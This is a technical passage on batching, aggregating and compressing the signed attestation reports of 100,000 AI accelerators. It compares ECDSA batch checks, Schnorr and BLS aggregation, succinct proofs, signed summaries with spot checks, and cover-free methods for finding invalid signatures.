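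With ECDSA, an unprotected sum is much worse, because it lets a forger invent reports that no chip signed. *Randomized Batch Verification of Standard ECDSA Signatures* (Karati, Das and Roychoudhury, 2014) recounts an attack in which a forger knows chip 1's secret key and wants a false report from chip 2. The forger picks a random point R₂ and a random s₂ for chip 2, which leaves the term v₂·pk₂ on the right-hand side of the sum. The forger then sets R₁ = v₂·pk₂ so that the same term appears on the left. The remaining terms are known multiples of P, so the forger can use chip 1's secret key to choose an s₁ that balances them. The batch passes even though both signatures would fail if checked individually.

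The trick works for any number of victims, since R₁ can be the sum of all their unwanted terms. In the example cluster, an operator who had extracted one chip's key could make all 110 outdated and silent chips look healthy.

### Random weights

The verifier can prevent cancellation by multiplying each chip's equation by a random number before adding it:

w₁·R₁ + … + wₙ·Rₙ = (w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ)·P + w₁v₁·pk₁ + … + wₙvₙ·pkₙ

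In the BLS example, suppose the verifier draws the weights 3 and 8. The genuine signatures would give 3 × 12 + 8 × 47 = 412, or 8Q, but the altered ones give 3 × 17 + 8 × 42 = 387, or 84Q. The errors of +5 and −5 no longer cancel because they contribute +15 and −40.

Suppose chip 1's signature is wrong and the verifier has already drawn every weight except w₁. The group has a prime number of points, so exactly one value of w₁ modulo that prime would make the total error zero and let the bad signature pass. If the verifier draws w₁ from 2^b possible values, the chance of drawing that value is at most 2^−b. *Practical Short Signature Batch Verification* (Ferrara, Green and colleagues, 2009) uses 80-bit weights, for which the chance is less than one in 10^24. A forger can't improve these odds by testing many forgeries beforehand, provided the verifier draws the weights only after receiving the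 signatures.

Camenisch and colleagues list more than half a dozen batch verification methods from the 1990s and 2000s that others later broke. A common mistake was to assume, without checking, that every submitted value belonged to the right group. This mistake is easy to avoid on P-384, because every point on the curve is in the group.

### The missing coordinate

The weighted equation needs the points R₁ to Rₙ, but each ECDSA signature contains only the x-coordinate of its point. A point R and its negative −R have the same x-coordinate. The verifier can calculate both with a square root but can't tell which one the chip used. This doesn't matter when the verifier checks one signature, because it computes u·P + v·pk and compares only the x-coordinate. But a batch of eight signatures has 256 possible combinations of signs, and a batch of 100,000 has 2^100,000.

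One extra bit per signature is enough to identify which of the two points is correct. The chip doesn't have to supply this bit, because anyone who checks the signature once in the ordinary way learns the full point. The operator can therefore compute the bits and send them with the signatures, which adds 12.5 kB for 100,000 signatures. The verifier doesn't have to trust the operator, because a wrong bit only makes the batch fail.

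The operator can even omit the bits by changing the sign of s whenever the y-coordinate of R is odd. If (r, s) is a valid signature, so is (r, −s), and the change turns R into −R, whose y-coordinate is even.

### How much time batching saves

In *Batch Verification of ECDSA Signatures* (2012), Das, Karati and colleagues measured the speedup on P-384 for batches of up to eight signatures by different signers. With the extra bit, checking eight together was 1.72 times as fast as checking them one by one. Without it, the best method, which treated the missing coordinates as unknowns and eliminated them algebraically, was 1.67 times as fast for batches of six or seven. A single multiplication took 7.3 milliseconds in their software, so one check took about 15 milliseconds. That is a hundred times as long as in the recent P-384 benchmark, so the ratios are more informative than the times.

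None of these measurements includes random weights, which add a multiplication for each signature. Karati and colleagues measured the effect of weights only for signatures by the same signer. On P-256, with the extra bit and 128-bit weights, the speedup for a batch of eight fell from 5.73 to 2.31. On the larger curve P-521, it fell from 5.83 to 3.27, so the speedup with weights on P-384 is probably between 2.31 and 3.27.

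Each chip signs its report and its attestation certificate with its own keys, but NVIDIA's provisioning keys sign the device identity certificates of many chips. The larger speedup for signatures from a single signer could therefore apply to about a third of the 299,970 signatures in the example cluster.

*Batch Verification of Modified ECDSA Signatures* (Keskinkurt Paksoy, ElSheikh and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of larger batches with weights, each containing 32 signatures with extra bits. The tests used code built on the OpenSSL library. On P-256, batching improved on one-by-one checking by 40.5 or 53.9 per cent, depending on how the signature was extended. On the curve that Bitcoin uses, the gain was only 17.2 or 30.9 per cent.

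For P-384, a 128-bit weight is a third as long as a full multiplier, so a weighted batch takes about 1.33 full multiplications per signature instead of two. By this count, 100,000 report signatures would take 10 seconds on one core instead of 15. Libraries have faster methods for adding up very many multiples, and a rough count of operations suggests these methods could cut the time to about three seconds. No published measurement appears to cover P-384 batches of that size.

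With batching, however, the verifier still receives all 9.6 MB of signatures and every message. If the batch fails, it also has to search for the bad signatures. Batching would be a reasonable upgrade for a busy verifier, but it wouldn't help one with a slow connection.

### Schnorr signatures on the same curve

A Schnorr signature consists of a point R = k·P and a number s = k + c·sk, where c is a hash of R, the public key and the message. The verifier checks that

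s·P = R + c·pk

Here every chip's s multiplies the same point P, so an aggregator can add the s values of different chips. The aggregator must keep every point R, because the verifier needs them to compute the hashes. Cryptographers call this half-aggregation because it removes about half of each signature.

In the toy group, chip A has secret key 7, picks k = 10 and gets c = 4, so its s is 10 + 4 × 7 = 38. Chip B has secret key 19, picks k = 25 and gets c = 5, so its s is 25 + 5 × 19 = 120, which is 19 modulo 101. The aggregator multiplies these s values by the weights 3 and 8 and adds them to get 266, which is 64 modulo 101. It sends 10P, 25P and 64. The verifier computes 3·(10P + 4·7P) + 8·(25P + 5·19P) = 1,074P = 64P and accepts.

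The weights are as necessary here as in a batch of ECDSA signatures. Without them, a forger who knows one chip's key could choose that chip's R to cancel another chip's term c·pk. The aggregator and every later verifier must use the same weights, so they compute them as a hash of all the points, keys and messages instead of drawing fresh random numbers. Changing any R then changes all the weights. Because the forger can also compute the hash, and so test guesses offline, the weights need about 128 bits.

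A compressed P-384 point takes 49 bytes. The signatures of 99,990 chips shrink from 9.6 MB to 4.9 MB, and checking them takes about as long as checking a batch of ECDSA signatures. The chips don't have to sign the same message or communicate with each other, so the SPDM report format could stay unchanged, including each chip's own nonce. A repaired version of SPDM-AggSig would need about as much space, since its verifier would also need one point per device.

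If the chips do sign a common message, they can produce a single signature of 97 bytes, but this takes two rounds. In the first round, every chip sends its point Rᵢ, and the aggregator adds them up to get R. In the second, the aggregator sends R back, every chip computes the same c from it and replies with sᵢ = kᵢ + c·skᵢ, and the aggregator adds up the replies. The result passes as one ordinary Schnorr signature under the aggregate public key:

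s·P = R + c·apk

Rogue keys are a danger here too, and the chips need the same kinds of defence as with BLS. In practical two-round schemes such as MuSig2, each signer also sends two points instead of one, which prevents forgeries when a signer takes part in several signings at once.

If a chip sends its point and then doesn't reply, the total R contains that point but the total s lacks the chip's contribution, so the equation fails. The aggregator can't fix this by removing the point, because that would change c and invalidate all the other replies. If each of 100,000 chips has a one in 100,000 chance of dropping out between the rounds, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, and then all the others have to start again.

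Splitting the cluster into 100 groups of 1,000 chips limits the repeated work. Each group then has a one per cent chance of having to repeat the procedure, and the 100 signatures together take only 9.7 kB.

A restart is also risky for the chips, which must never use the same k twice. If chip A answered c = 4 with 38 and, in a second attempt, c = 9 with 10 + 9 × 7 = 73, anyone could compute its secret key, (73 − 38)/(9 − 4) = 7. The firmware has to delete k after one reply, even if the power fails at that moment.

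Both versions require the chip maker to issue new signing firmware, which is impossible if the signing code is in read-only memory or the hardware holding the key only accepts ECDSA signing commands. If the maker can add signing code, BLS might be a better choice, since even a Raspberry Pi can make a BLS signature in software in 5.7 milliseconds. BLS would require a new key, but it would avoid the second round and let the verifier subtract chips that don't respond. Schnorr signatures are better mainly when the secret key must stay in hardware that can only compute on P-384.

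### Proving that the signatures are valid

The operator can also check the signatures and produce a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a proof that it checked them correctly. The proof is much shorter than the data it is about. To make it, the operator writes the signature check as a long list of equations over a finite field and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the operator.

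Generating a proof takes far more computation than checking it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable batch verification of ECDSA for blockchain using IVC*, tested several approaches on a virtual machine with eight cores and 16 GB of memory. Marlin, a system with short proofs, ran out of memory on more than one ECDSA signature. Spartan, which has a faster prover, could handle at most 2,048 signatures, taking 776 seconds to generate the proof and 21 seconds to check it.

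Their own scheme, BEATS, avoids the memory problem by working through the signatures in blocks:

1. The prover writes the check of one block, of between one and 32 signatures, as a set of equations.
2. It merges this set with the result of all earlier blocks into a single set of the same size. This step, called folding, uses random multipliers for the same reason as batch verification does, so that errors can't cancel.
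3. A chain of hashes records which signatures have gone in, so the prover can't substitute others.
4. After the last block, the prover makes one Spartan proof for the single set that remains.

With blocks of 32 signatures, BEATS took 45 seconds to prove 2,048 signatures and 0.44 seconds to verify the proof. With one signature per block, proving took 248 seconds and verification took 0.087 seconds. Memory use stayed below 1 GB. Verification was faster than ordinary signature checking from about 1,000 signatures, or from about 8,000 if the ordinary checks ran in parallel.

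At 45 seconds for 2,048 signatures, proving 100,000 would take about 37 minutes. Checking that proof should take around a second, since the checking time barely grows up to 16,384 signatures and grows only slowly after that. If the prover keeps all eight cores busy, proving one signature takes about 1,200 times as much computation as checking a P-384 signature. The proof would therefore reduce total computation only if more than about 1,200 verifiers used it.

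The 37-minute figure is probably too low for AI chips. BEATS works on secp256k1, the curve used by Bitcoin, and gets much of its speed from a second curve whose arithmetic matches it exactly. A prover for P-384 would need its own matching curve or would have to simulate one kind of arithmetic in another, which Liu and colleagues show takes many more equations. P-384 also uses numbers that are 50% longer than those in secp256k1.

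Proof sizes vary widely. Liu and colleagues cite Basefold, a recent system that proves a single ECDSA signature in 0.122 seconds on a server with 256 GB of memory. Its proof takes 5.5 MB, more than half as much as the signatures of the entire cluster. Another fast prover produces a proof of about 1 MB. For one signature, a BEATS proof is about 12 times as long as a Marlin proof, which usually takes about a kilobyte. That would put a BEATS proof at around 10 kB, and its size hardly changes as signatures are added.

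As built, BEATS saves the verifier time but doesn't reduce the data it receives, because the verifier needs every signature to recompute the chain of hashes. Liu and colleagues designed it this way because blockchains need the original signatures to settle disputes, but they note that the prover could withhold them. The verifier of a cluster would then receive 9.6 MB less data, but it would still need a separate message hash for every chip, which takes another 4.8 MB with SHA-384.

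To shrink everything to a few kilobytes, the proof would have to cover the reports as well, showing that each one contains the round's nonce, that its measurements match an approved version, and that its key is on the register. Most of the computation would then go into hashing. A standard hash like SHA-384 typically needs tens of thousands of equations for every 128 bytes of input, whereas BEATS checks a whole signature with about 4,000. Hashing a 3,200-byte report could take more than a hundred times as many equations as checking its signature. An operator with 100,000 accelerators might be able to produce such a proof once a day, but is unlikely to manage it every few minutes.

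The verifier must also trust the proof system and its software. BEATS needs no trusted setup, an initial step in Marlin and some other systems that lets anyone who keeps a secret value forge proofs later, but its security proof depends on an idealised model of the attacker. The older proof for this kind of folding covers fewer than 128 steps, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would need 3,125 steps even with blocks of 32.

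### Signed summaries

The simplest way to compress the evidence is to have someone check all of it and sign the result. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service already does this for small groups of devices. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, it has handled requests that cover several GPUs since August 2024, at first as an early-access feature. The service splits its answer into an overall token and a record for each device. The overall token contains one true-or-false result, the nonce and a hash of each device's record, so a verifier can keep the short token and ask for the records only when something looks wrong.

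Intel (2026) offers a similar service, Trust Authority, which covers a server's processor and up to eight GPUs in one request. Intel checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, and then signs a token that includes both results. If NVIDIA's service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no token, and the nonce may expire in the meantime. Customers can have a local component check the GPUs instead, but that component still gets reference measurements and revocation status from NVIDIA.

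At eight GPUs per request, the example cluster would need about 12,500 tokens. Raising the limit wouldn't help much, because the hash of each device's record takes about 100 characters in the format that Intel shows. A token for 100,000 chips would therefore be about 10 MB, slightly more than the signatures it replaces. A better design would replace the individual hashes with the root of a hash tree. A token with the root, the nonce, the three sets of measurements and two bits for the state of each chip would take about 25 kB. One ordinary ECDSA check would verify it, and the chips wouldn't have to change.

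However, the verifier has to trust the intermediary. Anyone who steals its signing key or alters its software can declare any cluster healthy. NVIDIA says its service runs in a secure enclave, a protected environment that can attest to its own software. A verifier who checks that attestation relies on the maker of the enclave's processor instead of the service's administrators.

Anyone verifying NVIDIA chips already has to trust NVIDIA to certify only real chips, so using its service adds less risk than using an unrelated party's. But an online signing key is easier to steal than one kept offline. A state inspecting a foreign cluster may be more concerned about data, because the service collects IP addresses and the identity of every GPU.

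### ESAU and its "untrusted" proxy

*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu et al., 2026) appears to remove the need for trust by letting the owner of many small devices delegate their attestation to an untrusted cloud service. Each device shares a secret key with the cloud and computes a message authentication code (MAC) instead of a signature. A MAC is a short tag that only someone with the same key can compute or check. The devices form a tree, and each combines its own tag with those from below by bitwise exclusive-or, so the combined tag never gets longer. The cloud recomputes all the tags, compares the result with the combined tag and checks each device's firmware hash.

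Hsu and colleagues measured the operations on a Raspberry Pi 4 with a separate security chip, where one attestation took 529 milliseconds. They then used the measured delays to simulate 100,000 devices. A round took 3.2 seconds when each device had two others below it in the tree and 1.7 seconds when each had eight. As with the other combined checks, a failure doesn't show which device caused it. The scheme compresses only the tags, so the devices still pass on all their firmware hashes.

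Hsu and colleagues assume that the cloud in ESAU is "honest but curious". It is untrusted only in the sense that it may try to learn secrets and use them to get into the devices, and it still follows the protocol. Their design keeps the cloud out of the devices by requiring a key from the owner too. Each device also hashes its firmware value with a nonce from the owner, which gives the owner some protection against false results.

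These MAC schemes don't help a regulator who suspects an AI cluster's owner, because the owner sets up the keys. Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, so a MAC can't serve as proof to a third party. A cluster intermediary should therefore keep the chips' ECDSA signatures, which it can't forge and can show to others.

### What spot checks restore

The verifier can use the chips' signatures to test an intermediary. The intermediary builds a hash tree over all the reports and includes the root in the summary it signs. The verifier then picks chips at random and asks for their full reports and certificates, with the 17 hashes that connect each report to the root. If a report is missing, invalid or different from the summary, the intermediary fails the test.

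Suppose the intermediary in the example cluster reports all 110 outdated and silent chips as healthy. The verifier needs to sample about 4,100 reports, or up to 58 MB, for a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of these chips. It can also check a fresh sample of 500 reports in each of nine rounds, which gives the same chance if the intermediary keeps misreporting the same chips.

Small deceptions are much harder to find. If the intermediary lies only about the 10 silent chips, the verifier must sample about 37,000 to have a 99 per cent chance of catching it, so it might as well download everything.

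The verifier must choose the sample itself, after receiving the summary, and treat a refusal to produce a report as a failure. Even the operator can then act as the intermediary, because it can't forge the signatures on the reports it may have to show.

### The four routes compared

The table covers only the signatures on the reports, for 100,000 chips and one processor core. Most of the times are estimates.

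| Method | Data the verifier receives | Checking time | Who or what needs extra trust | Change to the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA one by one | 9.6 MB | 15 s | Nobody | None |
| ECDSA in a batch | 9.6 MB | 3 to 10 s | Nobody | None |
| Schnorr, half-aggregated | 4.9 MB | 3 to 10 s | Nobody | New signing firmware |
| Schnorr, two rounds | 97 bytes, or 9.7 kB in 100 groups | Under 1 s | Nobody | New signing firmware and a common message |
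| Succinct proof, as in BEATS | 9.6 MB, plus perhaps 10 kB for the proof | About 1 s, after at least 37 minutes of proving | The proof system | None |
| Signed summary | 25 kB | Under 1 ms | The intermediary | None |
| Signed summary with 4,100 spot checks | Up to 58 MB, including whole reports | About 2 s, including certificates | Nobody, for deceptions involving 110 chips or more | None |

These figures exclude the messages, except in the last two rows. In today's reports, the messages are far larger than the signatures, so batching and half-aggregation barely change the total. Among the methods that work with existing chips, only the signed summary makes the evidence small, and spot checks can check it with little overhead if the verifier can tolerate missing a handful of bad chips. A verifier who must account for every chip still has to download all the reports or wait for a proof system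 that can cover them.

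## Collecting signatures across a cluster and locating the invalid ones

If future AI chips can sign with BLS, the cluster's machines can add up the signatures before anything leaves the building. Some of these machines may be faulty or dishonest, and some signatures may be invalid. One invalid signature makes the combined check fail for all 100,000 chips, without showing which chip caused the failure.

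### From chip to rack to verifier

Suppose the example cluster has 1,000 racks of 100 chips, arranged in ten rows of 100 racks. Each chip sends its 96-byte signature to a controller in its rack. The controller adds up the signatures and passes on the sum, along with one bit per chip to show which chips signed. The aggregators above it do the same with the sums they receive.

| Level | Machines | Each one adds up | Each one sends |
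|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 1,000 | 100 signatures | 109 bytes |
| Row | 10 | 100 sums | 1.3 kB |
| Cluster | 1 | 10 sums | 12.6 kB |

The 100 chips with outdated firmware sign other messages, so the aggregators also pass on a short list of exceptions, as in SANA.

Adding one rack's signatures takes 0.14 milliseconds at the speed measured for blst. One machine could receive all 9.6 MB of signatures and add them in 0.14 seconds, so the cluster doesn't need a tree for the arithmetic. A tree is more useful for checking signatures separately, because 1,000 rack controllers could check 100,000 BLS signatures in less than a tenth of a second, while one equally fast core would need 82 seconds.

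### What a dishonest aggregator can do

An aggregator needs no key, so anyone can act as one, including an attacker. In the toy group of order 101, chips A, B and C have public keys 7P, 19P and 30P. Their signatures on a message that hashes to 45Q are 12Q, 47Q and 37Q.

| What the aggregator does | Sum it sends | Chips it lists | Sum the verifier expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 96Q | A, B, C | 96Q | Accepted |
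| Drops C | 59Q | A, B | 59Q | Accepted, with C as silent |
| Drops C but lists it | 59Q | A, B, C | 96Q | Rejected |
| Alters the sum | 60Q | A, B, C | 96Q | Rejected |

If chip C doesn't respond, the aggregator can make it look healthy only by producing 37Q without C's secret key. The nonce prevents it from reusing an old signature. A dishonest aggregator can therefore hide healthy chips or make the check fail, but it can't forge a healthy report.

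An operator who wants to hide that a chip runs outdated firmware can have its aggregator drop the chip's signature and list the chip as silent. The verifier should therefore treat silence at least as seriously as a bad configuration, so that the operator gains nothing by hiding the evidence.

A row aggregator can check each partial sum and its list with two pairings, so it can identify the rack that an invalid sum came from. If the connections between machines are authenticated, the controller that sent the sum can't claim that another controller did. Dropped signatures are harder to attribute, because a chip that never answered looks the same as one whose answer the controller discarded. Sending each signature to two controllers helps if one of them is faulty, but not if the operator controls both.

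When a group has several controllers, each produces its own aggregate, and the next aggregator has to choose among them. *Wonderboom* (Avarikioti, Neiheiser and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can exploit the rule of choosing the aggregate with the most signatures. Dishonest signers send their signatures only to a dishonest aggregator. If five signers do this, that aggregator can leave out four honest signers and still have the most signatures. The paper proposes forwarding the largest aggregate along with one chosen at random.

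### Counting a chip twice

Backup controllers create another problem if their sums overlap. Suppose one controller adds A and B to get 59Q, and another adds B and C to get 84Q. Combining these sums counts B twice and gives 143Q, which equals 42Q. The correct sum for the three chips is 96Q, so the verifier rejects the result even though every signature in it is valid.

The sum contains B's signature twice, so B's public key must also count twice. The verifier then gets 7P + 2 × 19P + 30P = 75P, and 75 × 45 = 3,375 leaves a remainder of 42, which matches. To tell the verifier how often to count each key, the aggregators replace each chip's single bit with its multiplicity, the number of times its signature appears in the sum. Two bits per chip allow multiplicities up to three and take 25 kB for the cluster. The verifier must still count B as one healthy chip. It should also reject large multiplicities,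 because a signature whose multiplicity equals the group order would contribute nothing to the sum.

Keeping the groups disjoint is simpler. If each rack has a main controller and a backup, the row aggregator can use either controller's sum, but not both. An aggregator that still has B's own signature can instead subtract the extra copy.

### Handel: aggregation without a centre

If one machine in a plain tree fails, every signature below it is lost. *Handel* (2019) describes a protocol that avoids this by making every participant an aggregator. The participants first exchange signatures in pairs, then each pair exchanges sums with another pair, then each group of four with another four, and so on. The groups at each level are disjoint. If two sums overlap anyway, the receiver can still use the sender's own signature, which every message includes.

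Participants start each level without waiting for the previous one to finish. Every 20 milliseconds, each one sends its best sum so far to one peer on every active level. Checking a sum takes a few milliseconds, so an attacker could overload a participant with invalid ones. To limit this, each participant ranks its peers with a public random seed and considers only sums from a window of high-ranking senders. The window doubles after a successful check and shrinks to a quarter of its size after a failed one.

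The developers tested Handel on 2,000 small Amazon cloud servers in ten regions worldwide, with two participants per server. Combining 4,000 signatures took less than 900 milliseconds on average and used 56 KB of communication per participant. In a simulation with 32,000 participants, a quarter of them silent, combining the signatures took 1.2 seconds.

These times are encouraging for a cluster, where messages travel much shorter distances. But the 900-millisecond test stopped once 99 per cent of the signatures were in. If a cluster of 100,000 chips stopped at the same point, 1,000 could be missing, about nine times the 110 that the verifier has to find. The 4,000 participants also exchanged about 224 MB to combine signatures that take up 256 kB. Handel needs this traffic because its participants don't trust one another and each has to end up with the result, whereas on a cluster only the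 verifier needs it.

*Handel* also assumes that attackers can't interfere with messages between honest participants. A cluster's operator owns the network and can cut off any chip, so no aggregation protocol can guarantee that every signature gets through.

### Ethereum, the largest system in use

Ethereum is probably the largest deployment of BLS aggregation. Its validators, which vote on new blocks, numbered almost a million in early 2026, according to Avarikioti and colleagues. Many of them share a machine, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of proposals for confirming blocks faster, puts the number of separate computers at 8,000 to 10,000.

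Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds, and 32 slots make an epoch. Each validator votes once per epoch, so about 30,000 signatures arrive in each slot:

1. The slot's validators are split into up to 64 committees, each with at least 128 members.
2. Each member broadcasts its signature within its committee.
3. About 16 randomly chosen members of each committee add up the signatures and broadcast their sums.
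4. The validator that proposes the next block includes the best sum from each committee.

Each aggregate signature is 96 bytes and comes with a list of one bit per member. *Quantum Disruption* (2025) puts the data at a few kilobytes per slot.

The example cluster would produce about three times as many signatures per round as Ethereum does per slot. If it reported every hour, it would produce 2.4 million a day, compared with more than 200 million on Ethereum. Scale alone is therefore not a problem, but the two settings differ in other ways.

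Ethereum's validators belong to many owners, and they lose money when an aggregator, a validator chosen to combine signatures, drops their votes. Avarikioti and colleagues estimate that if a third of the validators were dishonest, about six committees a day would have no honest aggregator. They put honest validators' potential losses from all dropped votes at over $136 million a year. On an AI cluster, one operator owns both the chips and the aggregators, so it gains nothing by dropping signatures from healthy chips.

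Ethereum can also confirm a block with only two thirds of the votes, whereas the cluster's verifier needs an explanation for every missing chip.

Speed is less of an obstacle on a cluster. On Ethereum, a broadcast can take four seconds to reach 98 per cent of validators, which leaves little time in a slot to combine and check signatures. Wonderboom replaces most of the broadcasts with direct connections and uses a deeper tree. In a simulation with four processor cores per machine, delays of 100 milliseconds per message and a third of the validators faulty, it combined a million signatures in under four seconds. The simulator ran the real code for one machine in each role and simulated the others. A cluster has a tenth as many signers and much shorter delays.

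### Three kinds of failure

Chips can fail a round in three ways, and only one of them spoils the sum:

| Failure | Effect on the sum | What the aggregator does |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature on a bad configuration | None, once the verifier knows which message the chip signed | Lists the chip and its message |
| Silence | None, once the verifier leaves out the chip's key | Lists the chip as silent |
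| Invalid signature | The whole check fails | Has to find the chip first |

The example cluster has 100 failures of the first kind and 10 of the second, all of which the four-pairing check already handles.

An invalid signature may result from a computing error, corruption in transit or sabotage. The chip may also have received the wrong nonce, or the register may list an outdated key for it. If chip B in the toy group sends 48Q instead of 47Q, the sum is 97Q instead of 96Q. An error in A or C could have produced the same 97Q, so the verifier can't tell from the sum alone which chip's signature is invalid.

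Once the aggregator has found the chip whose signature is invalid, it can request a new signature, which fixes the problem if the fault was temporary. If the new signature is also invalid, the verifier has no more evidence about the chip than if the chip had not responded, and should count it as unresponsive.

### Searching by halving

Suppose 10 of the healthy chips send invalid signatures in one round. If the aggregator has kept the individual signatures, it can split them in half and check the sum of each half. It sets aside any half that passes and keeps splitting any half that fails, until only single signatures are left.

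*Identification of Multiple Invalid Signatures in Pairing-based Batched Signatures* (Matt, 2009) reports that finding w invalid signatures among N takes on the order of w(log₂(N/w) + 1) checks. For 10 among 100,000, that is 10 × (13.3 + 1), or about 143 checks, which take 0.39 seconds at the IETF draft's 2.7 milliseconds per check and 0.12 seconds at blst's speed. The aggregator also needs the sum for every half it checks. It can build all these sums from the bottom up in 0.14 seconds, because each combines two smaller ones, and it can prepare the sums of the keys before the round.

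The formula gives only the order of magnitude. If the aggregator checked both halves every time, it could need almost 300 checks. Ferrara and colleagues report that a technique by Law and Matt saves about half the time on large batches. It works because the error in a sum equals the combined errors of its two halves, so checking one half also gives the result for the other.

Suppose the toy group has a fourth chip, D, with secret key 11 and signature 91Q, and C sends 40Q instead of 37Q. The four signatures add up to 89Q instead of 86Q, so the two sides of the verification equation differ by a factor of g³, where g = e(P, Q). The aggregator checks A and B together and finds no error. The factor g³ must then come from C and D, so the aggregator doesn't need to check that pair together. It checks C alone and finds the same factor g³, which accounts for the whole error, so D's signature is valid.

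If only one signature is invalid, the aggregator can find it without splitting. It multiplies each signature and each key by the chip's position (1 for A, 2 for B and so on) and adds them up again. The error is now g⁹, which is g³ to the power of 3, so the third chip's signature is invalid. With 100,000 chips, a standard shortcut finds this exponent in several hundred multiplications.

Methods that cut the search short in this way need fewer checks. Matt reduced the average number of checks to the order of w, so it no longer grows with the number of signatures. *Identification of Multiple Invalid Pairing-based Signatures in Constrained Batches* (Matt, 2010) improved the search for batches of limited size, and that version was the fastest of those compared whenever fewer than half the signatures were invalid. For 10 bad signatures in a cluster, though, plain halving already takes well under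 a second, so the extra code may not be worth it.

Batch checking loses its speed advantage when too many signatures are invalid. In experiments from 2009, Ferrara and colleagues found that checking in batches, and halving any batch that failed, was faster than checking signatures one by one as long as fewer than 15 per cent were invalid. On the example cluster, 15 per cent would be 15,000 chips. That many failures would probably have a common cause, such as a wrong nonce, which the operator should fix before trying again.

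Ferrara and colleagues shuffled the signatures before searching. On a cluster it is better to keep each rack's signatures together, because neighbouring chips are more likely to fail together. If all 10 invalid signatures came from one rack, it would take about 10 checks to find the rack and about 43 more to find the chips.

### Sums that tolerate faults

Halving is impossible if nobody has kept the individual signatures. Hartung, Kaidel and colleagues (2016), in *Fault-Tolerant Aggregate Signatures*, solve this by sending several overlapping sums instead of one. Their smallest example combines six signatures into four sums:

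| Sum | Contains chips | If chip 1 is invalid | If chips 1 and 2 are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 4, 6 | Fails | Fails |
| Second | 1, 2, 5 | Fails | Fails |
| Third | 2, 3, 4 | Passes | Fails |
| Fourth | 3, 5, 6 | Passes | Passes |

If only chip 1's signature is invalid, the third and fourth sums confirm the other five chips. With two invalid signatures, every sum that includes chip 4 fails, so the verifier can't confirm chip 4 even though its signature is valid.

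To tolerate d faults, an arrangement must put every valid signature in at least one sum that contains none of the d invalid ones. Mathematicians call such an arrangement a d-cover-free family, because no d chips together cover all the sums that include another chip's signature.

Locating a single invalid signature takes little extra data. *Nested Cover-Free Families for Unbounded Fault-Tolerant Aggregate Signatures* (Idalino and Moura, 2022) adds each chip's signature to a different selection of half the sums. If one signature is invalid, only the sums that include it fail, and that selection identifies the chip. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 sums out of 20, which is enough for 100,000 chips. The scheme also includes the sum of all signatures, which the verifier checks first, so the other sums take no time to check when every signature is valid. For the example cluster, the 21 sums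 take 2 kB.

### The polynomial construction

For more than one fault, Hartung and colleagues assign a polynomial to each chip. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 47, and the polynomials have degree at most two:

f(x) = a + bx + cx²

Each of the three coefficients can take 47 values, so there are 47³ = 103,823 different polynomials, which is enough for 100,000 chips.

Each block has 47 sums, numbered from 0 to 46. The first block is for x = 0, the second for x = 1, and so on. In the block for x, each chip's signature goes into sum f(x). For example, chip 50,000 can get its coefficients from its position on the register, because 50,000 = 22 × 47² + 29 × 47 + 39. Its polynomial is therefore f(x) = 39 + 29x + 22x² modulo 47. The values at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 39, 43 and 44, so its signature goes into sum 39 of the first block, sum 43 of the second and sum 44 of the third.

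Two chips are in the same sum wherever their polynomials have the same value. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two values of x, since their difference has at most two zeros. One invalid signature can therefore make at most two of another chip's sums fail, and five can make at most ten fail. With 11 blocks, every chip with a valid signature still has at least one sum that passes.

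The 11 blocks contain 11 × 47 = 517 sums, which take 50 kB at 96 bytes each. The original construction uses all 47 blocks, contains 2,209 sums and tolerates 23 faults. *Embedding cover-free families and cryptographical applications* (Idalino and Moura, 2018) showed that 2d + 1 blocks are enough for d faults with polynomials of this degree. The verifier can also check the blocks in order and stop early, since three blocks are enough for one fault and each further fault needs two more.

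If the verifier has to check all 517 sums, the pairings take about 0.4 seconds at blst's speed. The aggregator adds each signature 11 times, which takes 1.5 seconds on one core. Chips that are silent or run outdated firmware don't count towards the five faults if the aggregator lists them.

Nodes near the top of the tree should compute the sums. Most of the 517 sums include signatures from the 100 chips in one rack, so a rack controller that computed them would send more than 40 kB, whereas the separate signatures take only 9.6 kB. For a row of 10,000 chips, the separate signatures take 960 kB, so sending the sums saves space.

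### When there are more faults than planned

With more than five invalid signatures, the verifier may be unable to confirm some valid chips. It never accepts a chip that didn't sign, because a sum that passes is ordinary evidence about every chip in it. How many valid chips it loses depends on where the faults are. If they are scattered at random, the 517 sums perform much better than the guarantee:

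| Invalid signatures | Valid chips the verifier can't confirm |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | None, guaranteed |
| 10 | Almost certainly none |
| 50 | About 1,000 |
| 100 | About 25,000 |

Faults in neighbouring chips can leave far more chips unconfirmed. The chips at positions 0 to 46 have the constant polynomials 0 to 46, so every sum in every block includes one of them. If all 47 sent invalid signatures, perhaps because their controller gave them the wrong nonce, all 517 sums would fail and the verifier could not confirm any chip. Shuffling the positions would avoid this worst case, but 100 invalid signatures from one rack would still leave about a quarter of the cluster unconfirmed.

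*Structure-aware combinatorial group testing* (Idalino and Moura, 2022) studies pandemic screening where infected people are likely to be in the same classroom. The method also works for racks, using one set of sums to find the rack and another to find the chips in it. For 1,000 racks, the first set needs 13 sums, with each rack in a different selection of six. The second set has 100 sums, one for each place in a rack, and each contains the chips in that place across all the racks. These 113 sums take 11 kB and locate any number of invalid signatures, provided they are all in one rack. An aggregator that sent these and the 517 polynomial sums would need 60 kB and could handle either five faults anywhere or a whole faulty rack.

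Hartung and colleagues assume that the aggregator works correctly. A dishonest aggregator can replace all the sums with random points, which leaves the verifier unable to confirm any signature. A few damaged sums are easier to tolerate. With a twelfth block, every valid chip has at least two good sums despite five faults, so it can still be verified if any one sum is lost.

### Which method to use

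| Situation | Method | Cost for the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Rack controllers can compute pairings | Check each rack's sum before passing it on | Under 1 ms per rack, plus about 8 checks to find one invalid signature |
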